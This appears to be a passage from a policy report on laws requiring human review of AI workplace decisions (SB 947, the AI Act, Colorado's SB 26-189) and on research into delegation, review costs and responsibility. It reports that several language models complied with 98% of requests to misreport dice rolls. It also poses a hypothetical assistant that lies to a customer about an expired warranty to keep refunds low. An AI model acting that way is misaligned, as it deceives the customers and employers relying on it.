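The law does not define "primarily relies". Suppose the retailer dismisses Tom, the packer whom the warehouse manager suspects of breaking plates, because software ranked him worst for breakages and a supervisor once called him careless. The retailer could argue that the ranking was only one of several factors, so it did not need corroboration.

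The law makes that argument harder to win by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must show that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But this clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties refer to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" appears to be left over from earlier drafts, and an employer might argue that the burden doesn't shift when it dismisses someone.

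A larger weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If the ranking came from the Monday report's 118 complaints, she could reread them and confirm that Tom's name comes up most often. But she wouldn't see the 22 complaints with photographs that the assistant skipped, which might show that another packer broke more plates.

An earlier version would have made this less likely by requiring a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and gather supporting information, according to a California Legislature analysis. CDF Labor Law still advises that a manager will need to look at evaluations, personnel files, work samples, peer reviews and witness interviews. That is sensible practice, but the final text lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

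When the employer tells an employee of a decision that relied primarily on the system, it must give her a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact and state that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used.

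Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Lawmakers removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from management by algorithm. Some work under federal aviation and defence rules is exempt.

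Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. The National Law Review reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". According to HR Dive, he also expected the state's forthcoming privacy regulations to address some of the same concerns. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) with the law he signed a year later.

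| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the rights | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | At least 30 days before a new system starts, plus notice to job applicants | None |
| The reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other information |
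| If the output doesn't hold up | No specific rule | The employer may not use it |
| What the worker can see | A copy of the past 12 months' data | A description of the data |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once someone shows it used a system |

The new law therefore covers fewer people and requires less advance notice, but it gives the outcome of the review legal effect. Under SB 7, an employer could have used the ranking even if the reviewer found it unconvincing, as long as it didn't rely on the ranking alone. SB 7 would also have barred employers from using customer ratings as a system's only or main input for decisions about workers. SB 947 has no such rule, although a retailer's AI assistant could easily turn a week of angry customer reviews into a score for each employee.

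### Oversight by design in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them. High-risk systems include those used to hire people, decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance, but not an assistant that drafts replies about broken lamps.

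These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the AI omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The AI Act doesn't require employers to show that the people overseeing an AI system catch its mistakes. A well-designed screen and training can help a manager review outputs properly, but the manager may still approve them without checking.

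### A second look, on request

Colorado's SB 26-189 gives people a right to review after a decision is made. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's earlier AI act, which had required duties of care and risk assessments for "high-risk" systems. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the switch to requiring notice the most significant structural change.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" a decision about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This is a much lower threshold than "solely" or "primarily". If the retailer's software scores an employee and the score changes the outcome of a close decision to dismiss her, Colorado's rules apply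 even if her manager spent a week considering it.

The employer must explain the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. The employee can ask how to correct wrong data about her and can request "meaningful human review". Colorado's law defines this review in more detail than the other laws do. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, be trained in how to conduct the review, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also know the system's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of input data and the main factors behind the output, and must "not default to the system output".

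The requirement for primary evidence is particularly useful. For Tom, it should mean that the reviewer looks at the complaints and photographs rather than the assistant's summary of them. A reviewer who hears from him may also learn something that isn't in the records, such as that he was on holiday the week the plates broke. An employee who checks the decision beforehand, with only the software's data, can't discover that.

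But the employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, which may clarify how much cost excuses an employer from offering it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a business gets 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

Colorado's act also exempts a lot of ordinary workplace software, including tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, draft, translate or organise information for human review of administrative work. Routine scheduling and the sorting of customer-service requests are exempt too, when they don't materially influence an important decision. The Monday report could therefore describe each breakage without falling under the act, but might be covered if it ranked the packers and the retailer used the ranking to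 decide whom to dismiss.

The GDPR and the UK's new rules also provide for human intervention after some automated decisions. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. Colorado sets a deadline for the explanation but not for the review.

### Opting out, or appealing instead

California's privacy regulations come closest to a right to refuse. They took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025), but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions (Foley & Lardner, *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*).

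From then on, a business that uses technology to wholly or substantially replace human decision-making in a significant decision about someone must tell them beforehand and let them opt out. It must offer at least two ways to opt out, such as an online form and a phone number. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, the business can't demand extra identification before it processes the request.

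The exceptions remove much of this right. A business need not honour an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. People can then ask for the decision to be reconsidered, but they can't stop the business from using the software to make it. Employers also have exceptions for certain hiring decisions and, as the National Law Review explains, for allocating work and setting pay, provided that the technology doesn't discriminate unlawfully. Those two exceptions don't cover dismissals, but an employer that automated them could offer an appeal instead of an opt-out.

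Appeals can mean less work for a business than opt-outs. If 100 of the 1,000 people subject to an automated decision opt out, someone has to decide 100 cases from scratch, whereas if only the 30 people who got a bad result appeal, there are just 30 cases to reconsider. But those 30 people have already lost something, and the reviewer starts with a decision that went against them.

None of these duties apply if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. The National Law Review lists three conditions for this. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision.

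None of these laws lets an employee refuse to use an AI assistant for her own work, such as writing emails. They protect people whom software evaluates, including employees it scores. If her employer makes the assistant compulsory, she can refuse only if her manager agrees or if a union agreement or another law allows it.

### Reaching a person

A right to human review is of little use to a customer who can't get past a chatbot, because he may not have received any decision yet. Spain addressed this problem in December 2025 with a customer-service law, Ley 10/2025. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms, and gave them twelve months to adapt. They must not use automated answering as the only way to get help, and they must answer 95% of requests for a person within three minutes on average.

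The waiting limit matters as much as the right itself. The retailer's 30-minute queue, which made its chatbot quicker on average, would fail the Spanish standard if the law covered the retailer.

The EU has a narrower rule for financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 2026. A consumer dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

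The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require businesses to tell customers when they are talking to an AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States if they ask. The bill also includes measures against moving call centres abroad, so someone may support it without supporting a right to avoid AI.

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a health care provider that uses AI to write to a patient about her clinical information must say so and tell her how to contact a human provider. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The doctors in the simulation who sent faulty drafts unedited would presumably have counted as reviewers if they had read the drafts, even though most missed each error.

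### Two hundred warnings in an hour

Suppose a warehouse company uses software that proposes a written warning for anyone who packs too slowly. A manager with the authority to reject any of these warnings confirms 200 of them in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and rejects none.

The table gives the most likely result under each standard, assuming they all already apply. Courts have not yet tested most of them on facts like these.

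| Standard | Does it cover a warning? | Did the manager do enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, and the UK's test | Only if the warning has a serious effect, such as lost pay | Probably not, if he was only confirming the software's choice |
| SB 947 | Probably, as a disciplinary decision | Only if he compared each warning with supporting data |
| California's privacy regulations | Perhaps not, unless it affects pay or the job itself | No, if analysing the output takes longer than 18 seconds |
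| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Probably not, unless it affects pay or the job itself | No, but he needs to do a full review only if an employee asks |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, because the software evaluates workers | Unclear, because the Act sets no minimum time |

Whether 18 seconds is enough to review a warning depends on what the manager has to check. If the screen shows "target 60 parcels an hour, packed 31", he can compare the two numbers in that time. Doing so may count as the corroboration SB 947 requires, since the law lets him use the system's own data. But if a conveyor belt had broken down that morning, the numbers would be correct and the warning would still be unfair. To find out, he would have to look at the maintenance log or ask the employee, and he can't do that 200 times in an hour.

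During the drafting of California's privacy regulations, some commenters asked for the rules to give reviewers enough time and resources. They said that preventing automation bias requires reasonable limits on how many cases a person handles. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its response to the comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency declined to add those words, saying that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources".

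This reply would count against the manager, but an employer who read only the regulations would miss it. Other commenters wanted a looser test that required a reviewer only to be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, not to look at each one. The agency rejected that too, though it added that a reviewer needn't examine "all" information. So a manager who carefully checked 20 of the 200 warnings and approved the rest unchecked would have a weak claim to have been involved in the other 180.

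Proper review would also cost more. At five minutes each, the 200 warnings would take nearly 17 hours and cost $500 at $30 an hour, compared with $30 for the manager's one hour. Skipping the work therefore saves about $2.35 per warning. The penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation, so if each unchecked warning counts as one violation, skipping review pays off only if the chance of a penalty is below about one in 200. An employer could reasonably guess that the chance is lower than that, because employees can't sue under the law and the Labor Commissioner "may" enforce it, rather than "shall" as in SB 7.

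If 5% of the warnings were wrong, ten employees would face an unfair warning. A manager who did as well as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would stop one or two of the ten. The other eight or nine employees would receive a notice saying that a human had reviewed and corroborated the decision.

### Whether review duties protect bad systems

That notice illustrates a criticism by Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security. He also argued that they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can respond to objections by pointing to the human overseer,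 and that when a system fails, the overseer gets the blame instead of the people who chose it.

Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to employers. A warehouse company would find it hard to defend software that warns workers unfairly if nobody could intervene, but much easier if it could point out that a manager confirms every warning.

The criticism is strongest against laws under which human involvement removes other protections. Under California's privacy regulations, a business that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to offer notice before use, an opt-out or access to information about the decision. If the reviewer only appears genuine, the people affected lose those rights and get little in return. Several commenters warned the agency about this and said businesses had used the same strategy to avoid New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Article 22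 creates a similar incentive by covering only decisions that are "solely" automated, although the Uber and SCHUFA rulings have reduced it.

The California agency replied that a business can't "self-certify out of coverage", because claiming human involvement without providing it breaks the law. This is fair in principle, but someone still has to find out how the reviewer works, and the employee who received the warning can't see that the reviewer spent 18 seconds on it.

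Colorado's law is less exposed to the criticism. Its duties depend on whether the software materially influenced the outcome, so an employer can't escape them by having someone sign off on every decision. The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test for accuracy and meet data standards, so human oversight isn't its only safeguard. SB 947 partly answers the criticism by barring employers from using output that a reviewer can't corroborate. That rule can work only if reviewers check the output carefully instead of corroborating everything.

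Supporters of review duties can also point out that a poor check may be better than none. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) says automated systems are far more efficient than people, but warns that relying on them for life-changing decisions can be hazardous. If employers are going to use such systems anyway, a manager who stops only two in ten unfair warnings still helps two people. Green would reply that some employers wouldn't use the system at all without the comfort of a human check. There is little direct evidence on how often that would happen, so this part of his argument is hard to judge.

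His criticism applies less to the right to a later review than to routine sign-off. An employee who contests a warning brings new information and has a reason to press the point, and the reviewer handles a few disputed cases instead of 200 similar ones. But the right helps only people who know about it and feel safe using it, and someone on a temporary contract may prefer to accept an unfair warning.

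Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm before it does so, and show evidence that people can oversee it as the agency plans. The public would then be able to approve or reject the plan. Neither SB 947 nor Colorado's law requires such evidence from an employer. The warehouse company could gather some by planting false warnings in the manager's queue, as the retailer could with refunds. If the manager confirmed them all, the company could not honestly tell its staff that a person had checked their cases.

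## Whether keeping a say makes people hand over more

Green's argument that oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt depends on people accepting AI more readily when a person is involved, and there is good evidence that they do. In-Mind reports that, in a growing number of studies, people affected by AI decisions felt more comfortable when a human took part. Even a purely symbolic human role can make the process feel more familiar, as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays with a phone.

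Feeling comfortable with AI is different from giving it work. Suppose the retailer lets employees edit the assistant's drafts, which they previously had to send unchanged or discard. An employee who used to ignore the drafts may start using them (*uptake*). A colleague who used them only for delivery questions may start using them for angry complaints too (*extent*). Customers may get better or worse replies (*results*). An experiment that measures one of these effects doesn't settle the others.

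### Adjusting a forecast

The best-known evidence on uptake predates today's AI assistants. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that most people would rely on a forecasting formula if they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it make mistakes, they tended to avoid it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. One proposed explanation is that people expect a formula to make mistakes but think a human could be perfect.

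*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula if they could change its answers. In the first of three experiments, 288 people estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model could make the estimates for them, and they knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

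One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and ignoring them. Another group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third group could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. The rest saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

Across the experiments, people were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference. Those who could modify forecasts were also more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was better, and more likely to use a model for later forecasts. That last result is the strongest evidence from the experiments that control leads people to delegate more, but it concerns more forecasts of the same kind rather than new kinds of work.

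The effect may have little to do with machines, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

If a small amount of control is enough to make people hand over more, an employer can easily offer it. But a vendor could add a nearly useless control just to get customers to accept the product. Feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a control works. Yan's participants, for example, felt just as much in control when they set their own rules, although they blocked fewer of the assistant's oversteps.

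The model in these experiments was also much simpler than a workplace assistant. It produced one number per student, and participants knew its average error. The retailer's employee rarely knows how often the assistant is wrong, and she can't adjust an email by ten points as she could a number.

### More uptake, less accuracy

Sele and Chugunova (2024) measured both uptake and results in an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short profiles to predict other people's scores in a maths test. They chose between advice from another person and advice from the statistical model used in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. The researchers selected human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, according to their Oxford Law Blogs post, *Putting a Human in the Loop*. Participants knew only that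 both sources were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

When students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust the advice, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions. They also changed the algorithm's advice less often than the human advice, although the advice from both was nearly the same.

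But the students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did adjust it, they tended to change it by less. The students therefore failed to catch the worst mistakes, which is the reason people usually give for having a human reviewer. Perhaps a profile that misled the model also misled the students, who had no other information about the person.

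Dietvorst and colleagues found that adjustable forecasts improved results, while Sele and Chugunova found that adjustments made them worse. The two findings are compatible because the alternatives differed. Dietvorst's participants who rejected the model used their own, less accurate forecasts, so persuading more of them to use it helped. In Sele and Chugunova's ETH experiment, students who rejected the algorithm got equally good advice from a person, so switching to the algorithm gained them nothing and only the adjustments could change their results.

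A calculation shows when the gain from uptake is worth the harm from adjustments. Suppose the retailer's buyer forecasts next month's sales of 100 products. Her own forecasts are off by 30 units on average (h), the assistant's by 20 (m), and the assistant's forecasts after she has adjusted them by 23 (a). If she can't change the assistant's forecasts, she uses them for 40% of products (u), and if she can, for 70% (v). Letting her adjust them reduces the average error if

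v × (h − a) > u × (h − m).

Here 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, which is more than 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the average error falls from 26 units to 25.1. The improvement comes entirely from her using the assistant more often. If the retailer had already made the assistant's forecasts compulsory, so that u and v were both 100%, letting her adjust them would raise the average error from 20 units to 23.

The example assumes that her adjustments make the forecast worse. If she knows that a competitor's lamp shop is about to close, her changes may improve it, and the retailer would gain from them even if its staff already had to use the assistant.

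If an employer stops staff from editing an AI system's output, they may alter the data they enter instead, where nobody can see the changes. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose job had become entering data into an AI system and passing on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to influence the outcome.

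One compromise is to limit the size of adjustments. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts only within limits did better in the long run, after feedback, than those who could change them freely, and were about as satisfied. Such limits suit sales forecasts, where most errors are a matter of degree, but would be a mistake for refunds. If the assistant proposes $70 for a customer who has already accepted a replacement, the right amount is zero, but an employee who could change it by at most $10 would have to pay $60.

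### What people want to keep

An agent carries out many steps, so keeping a say in its work involves more than changing a number. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment by Gaole He and colleagues in which 248 people used a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected both trust and performance. The experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's February 2026 study may have approved fewer actions individually because they could interrupt the agent, but the study can't show this because every user had that option.

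Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults with experience of AI how much they would want an AI to do in nine imaginary tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (nothing) to 4 (everything), the average for workplace tasks was 1.96. Participants wanted the AI to do the entire task in 11% of workplace cases, compared with 25% for communication tasks such as translation. Across all areas, they trusted a team of a person and an AI about as much as a human worker, and an AI alone somewhat less.

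Participants who wanted at least some help from AI also described how it should do the task. One wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this *bounded autonomy* and say that participants often favoured it. Participants explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the usable answers, which is thin support for "often". More people may have wanted that right without mentioning it, since they weren't asked about approval. Participants asked the AI to help or work alongside them in 66% of the answers, and to do the task itself in 48%. About a quarter of the answers included both requests.

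People who thought a task needed more collaboration with the AI didn't want the AI to do noticeably more or less of the task, once the researchers had adjusted for trust and other factors. So people can want to stay involved and still hand over a lot. Trust made a much bigger difference, as each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with wanting about half a point more automation.

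The participants were members of the public. Most were positive about AI, and many may never have done the work tasks they judged. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues that asked workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

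One Microsoft product manager in a 2025 study by Ulloa and colleagues said the risks of spreading incorrect information were too great to trust an AI's output without a quick way to check it. Better review tools might well persuade that manager to delegate more. Another, a former journalist, wouldn't let AI write because "I value my own voice". An edit button wouldn't address this objection, because the manager wants to do the writing and isn't mainly worried about mistakes. Wheeler and colleagues likewise found that people wanted less automation if they feared it would make life less fulfilling. A say in the result should therefore increase delegation among people who worry about errors, but have little effect on those who value the task itself.

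### Saying and doing

What people say about AI can differ from what they do with it, even when the question is simple. Ulloa and colleagues compared how often product managers said they used generative AI with records of their Microsoft Copilot use. The correlation was 0.37, where 1 would mean the two measures ranked everyone in the same order. Some of the difference may come from managers who used other AI tools, which the Copilot records wouldn't include. Still, if people can't report accurately how often they use AI, their predictions of what they would delegate to a future agent deserve less weight.

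In surveys, people tend to say that machines shouldn't make moral decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 participants to make or delegate a moral decision. They could give $5 to a charity that would buy a mosquito net for one child, or $7 to one that would provide vitamin A for seven children. In most versions of the task, the researchers paid out one donation in ten. Some participants could delegate to an AI and others to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome.

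Among the 800 people in the first experiment, mostly students, 17% delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI and 7% when they could give it to a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Most people chose for themselves, but they were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person.

The second experiment also included a version in which no money would be paid. Participants delegated to the AI 26% of the time when the choice was imaginary and 30% when it was real. They delegated to a human 21% of the time when the choice was imaginary and 16% when it was real. A survey based on imaginary decisions would therefore have understated how often participants delegated to the AI and overstated how often they delegated to a person.

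People who delegated a decision felt less responsible than those who made it themselves, and the difference was larger when they delegated to an AI. Feeling less responsible could be a reason for delegating as well as a result of it. Hüholt and Szech also found that participants rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate a real decision to it than when the decision was imaginary. They interpret this as self-justification, in which people who want to avoid a hard choice persuade themselves that the AI is good at making it.

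These participants gave up all control and information about the result, so the experiment shows that people sometimes delegate without keeping any say. The retailer's manager might be glad to let software choose which of two employees loses her shifts. If he had to approve the choice, he would face the decision he was trying to avoid, and might delegate less. An approval step could therefore discourage people from delegating unpleasant decisions, even if it encourages them to delegate forecasts. Neither Dietvorst and colleagues nor Hüholt and Szech tested this.

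### One permitted action

People who keep a say may also remain formally responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they feel responsible too. In the experiment, 274 people watched videos of a self-flying delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

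Participants with a single permitted action felt less morally responsible for a drone crash than those with two, four or six. Having six options rather than two made no clear difference. Participants with one option did not hold the drone's developer more responsible instead.

Decisions were also best when the AI left only one option, because the simulated AI never removed the right action while the outcome still depended on the choice. Leaving two or four options brought no clear improvement over six. With a perfect AI, then, the drone was safest when the person had nothing to decide. But real systems make mistakes, and if the AI had left only a wrong action, the participant could have done nothing useful.

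In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People with several options still said afterwards that they felt more responsible. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented. But the result is also consistent with the idea that having a choice of buttons makes people feel responsible for outcomes they can't change.

An approval prompt resembles the single-action version because it offers one proposed action and the chance to refuse. Participants given that version refused in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusal was a *pseudo-choice*, since doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Whether a workplace prompt offers a real choice depends on what happens after the employee refuses. Refusing a doubtful refund is useful because it keeps the money in the account while the employee investigates. If a customer's order will be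 cancelled unless an employee approves the assistant's only suggestion within a minute, the employee's position is closer to that of the participants watching the drone.

The researchers' earlier paper on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice*, reports that people with only one option also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and that these effects grew over the ten rounds. Among those with more than one option, people who felt more autonomous made better decisions, though they may have felt that way because they were doing well. Ten short videos are a weak basis for predicting how someone will feel after a year of approving refunds, but the worsening over the ten rounds is discouraging.

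### Vague goals and dishonest results

Responsibility can also weaken before the AI starts, when someone gives it a goal and leaves the methods open. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with dice in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants earned one cent for each point they reported on ten rolls that only they could see, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

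| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| The participant chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues argue that someone who turns a dial towards profit can benefit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat, while someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" must know they are asking it to.

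When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a chatbot, about a quarter said they asked for some cheating. There was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Human agents often refused to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The most effective remedy was to end the user's instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting the dice. A general reminder about fairness was less effective.

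All four models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The sums were also tiny, and people may behave better when a customer would suffer. But the results for the dial come from people's choices and don't depend on how capable the model is.

The retailer's assistant could have a similar setting. Suppose a manager tells it to "keep refunds as low as possible" without asking it to lie, and it tells a customer that her lamp's warranty has expired when it has three months left. If an employee had to approve each refusal and could see the warranty date next to the draft, she would have to stop the false statement or knowingly send it. That might restore some of people's moral reluctance to cheat, though the dice experiments varied how people gave instructions and didn't test a later check. Requiring approval could also make matters worse if the manager sets a more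 aggressive goal because he expects the employee to catch anything improper.

### Who answers for an approved mistake

If the employee approves the false statement without noticing, the record shows only her name. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest person, even if she had little control over it. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Faas and colleagues similarly warn that overseers with few real options can become scapegoats.

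Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if her actions contributed to it and she understood enough about the situation. An employee who clicks a button to approve a refund meets the first condition in a thin sense, because the refund wouldn't have gone out without her click, but the button does nothing by itself to help her understand the situation.

In the earlier refund example, an employee approved $70 for a customer who had already accepted a replacement lamp. She is partly responsible for the mistake if his message was on her screen, she had time to read it and she could refuse. If the assistant's summary left the message out, she had no reason to suspect anything, and the error was someone else's even though her name is on the approval. If the message was there but she had 18 seconds for each request, like the manager confirming warnings,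 most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that pace.

It is reasonable to expect her to have refused anything she couldn't check if refusing is easy, but much less so if every refusal adds to a queue for which her manager holds her accountable. The retailer could give her a third button, "I can't judge this", which sends the request to someone with more information and doesn't count against her. If she used it for 40 requests a day, the retailer would also learn that its prompts leave out something important.

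There is a good case for recording who approved an action. A person who knows her name will be on a refund has a reason to read the request, and a customer needs someone who can explain what happened. A product manager in Ulloa and colleagues' study who had delegated a newsletter to AI described the AI as responsible but felt "still accountable" because the newsletter went out under the manager's name. This accountability was fair because the manager could read the whole newsletter and rewrite any part of it before it was sent.

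Blaming the approver is less useful when most people would have made the same mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command. An employer that disciplined one of them and gave the job to another would probably get the same result, and the prompt would be no better. A fairer investigation would also examine what the screen showed, how many requests the employee had already answered that day, and what would have happened if she had refused.

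The approval log could hold most of those answers. Besides the employee's name, it could include a copy of what she saw, the options she had, and who set the refund limit and the daily quota. If the same mistake appeared under five employees' names but only one manager's settings, the retailer would know to ask that manager first.

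## What checking costs, and which work is worth delegating

An employee who is accountable for mistakes must still decide how long to spend checking for them. At a single approval gate, the retailer only had to weigh an interruption against the loss it might prevent. An employee delegating a whole task must also consider the time she spends explaining what she wants, the time she may spend redoing the work if it is wrong, and the option of doing it herself.

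### Three ways to produce the Monday report

The expected cost of delegating a task has four parts: the time to specify it (S), the time to review the result (R), the loss from errors that get through, and the rework when the reviewer finds one (W). In symbols, it is

S + R + p × (1 − d) × L + p × d × W,

where p, d and L are the chance of an error, the detection rate and the loss from an undetected error, as at the approval gate. Without review, R and d are zero, which leaves S + p × L.

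Suppose an employee needs 30 minutes to write the complaints report herself. If she delegates it to the assistant, she spends 5 minutes specifying it and 8 reviewing it. The assistant's report contains a serious error one week in five. She catches 70% of these errors, and each one she catches takes 20 minutes to fix. When she misses one, she spends an hour answering colleagues' questions and the warehouse team spends two hours on a problem that doesn't exist, so the firm loses three hours in all. The figures are invented, and the table gives the expected time in minutes.

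| How she produces the report | Cost to her | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Writes it herself | 30 | 30 |
| Delegates it without review | 17 | 41 |
| Delegates it and reviews it | 19.4 | 26.6 |

Skipping the review saves her 2.4 minutes a week but loses the firm 14.4. She has worked out the effect on her own time correctly, so she isn't being careless or biased. Even if she caught every error, reviewing would take her 17 minutes (5 + 8 + 0.2 × 20), the same as not reviewing.

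An instruction to review the report won't change this if nobody can tell whether she did. If the firm allowed her more than 2.4 minutes for the review, it would be worth her while, but she could take the time and still not read the report. A penalty for missed errors would get her to review if it were equivalent to between about 77 and 237 minutes of her time. Above that, she would go back to writing the report by hand, which costs the firm more than reviewed delegation.

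A better remedy is to make the report easier to judge. If she could catch the same share of errors in under 5.6 minutes, she would choose to review it without any reward or penalty. The firm can therefore save much more than the few minutes cut from each review.

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that her own reports contain no errors. If one in twenty did, writing the report herself would take up an average of 39 minutes of the firm's time instead of 30, and delegation would look better.

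### Small differences in checking ability

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a general model of this conflict. A worker knows how often she and the AI succeed, and she chooses how much work to delegate and how much effort to put into checking it, based on what is best for her. More checking finds more errors, but each extra minute finds fewer than the last. When she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Compared with her, the firm gives more weight to the result relative to her effort. Workers differ in how easily they can do the task and in how good they are at finding the AI's errors.

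In this model, delegating brings the same expected gain or loss on every task, so a worker delegates either everything or nothing. In the complaints report example, suppose the employee bears the full 180-minute loss from a missed error. Delegating with review then takes her 49 − 32d minutes on average, where d is the share of errors she catches. This equals the 30 minutes she needs to write the report herself when d is about 59%. If she catches 58% of errors, she writes every report herself, while a colleague who catches 61% delegates every report, although this saves him only about half a minute each time. Their manager might conclude that she dislikes AI, even though the two differ only slightly in how well they check.

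The switch makes almost no difference to a worker near the threshold, but it can hurt the firm. Huang and colleagues show that some workers check well enough to benefit from delegating, but not well enough for their employer to benefit. A better AI can also make results worse. In their main numerical example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the AI's rate rises to 70%, some workers who are efficient at the task but poor at checking stop doing it themselves and delegate it unchecked, so their success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

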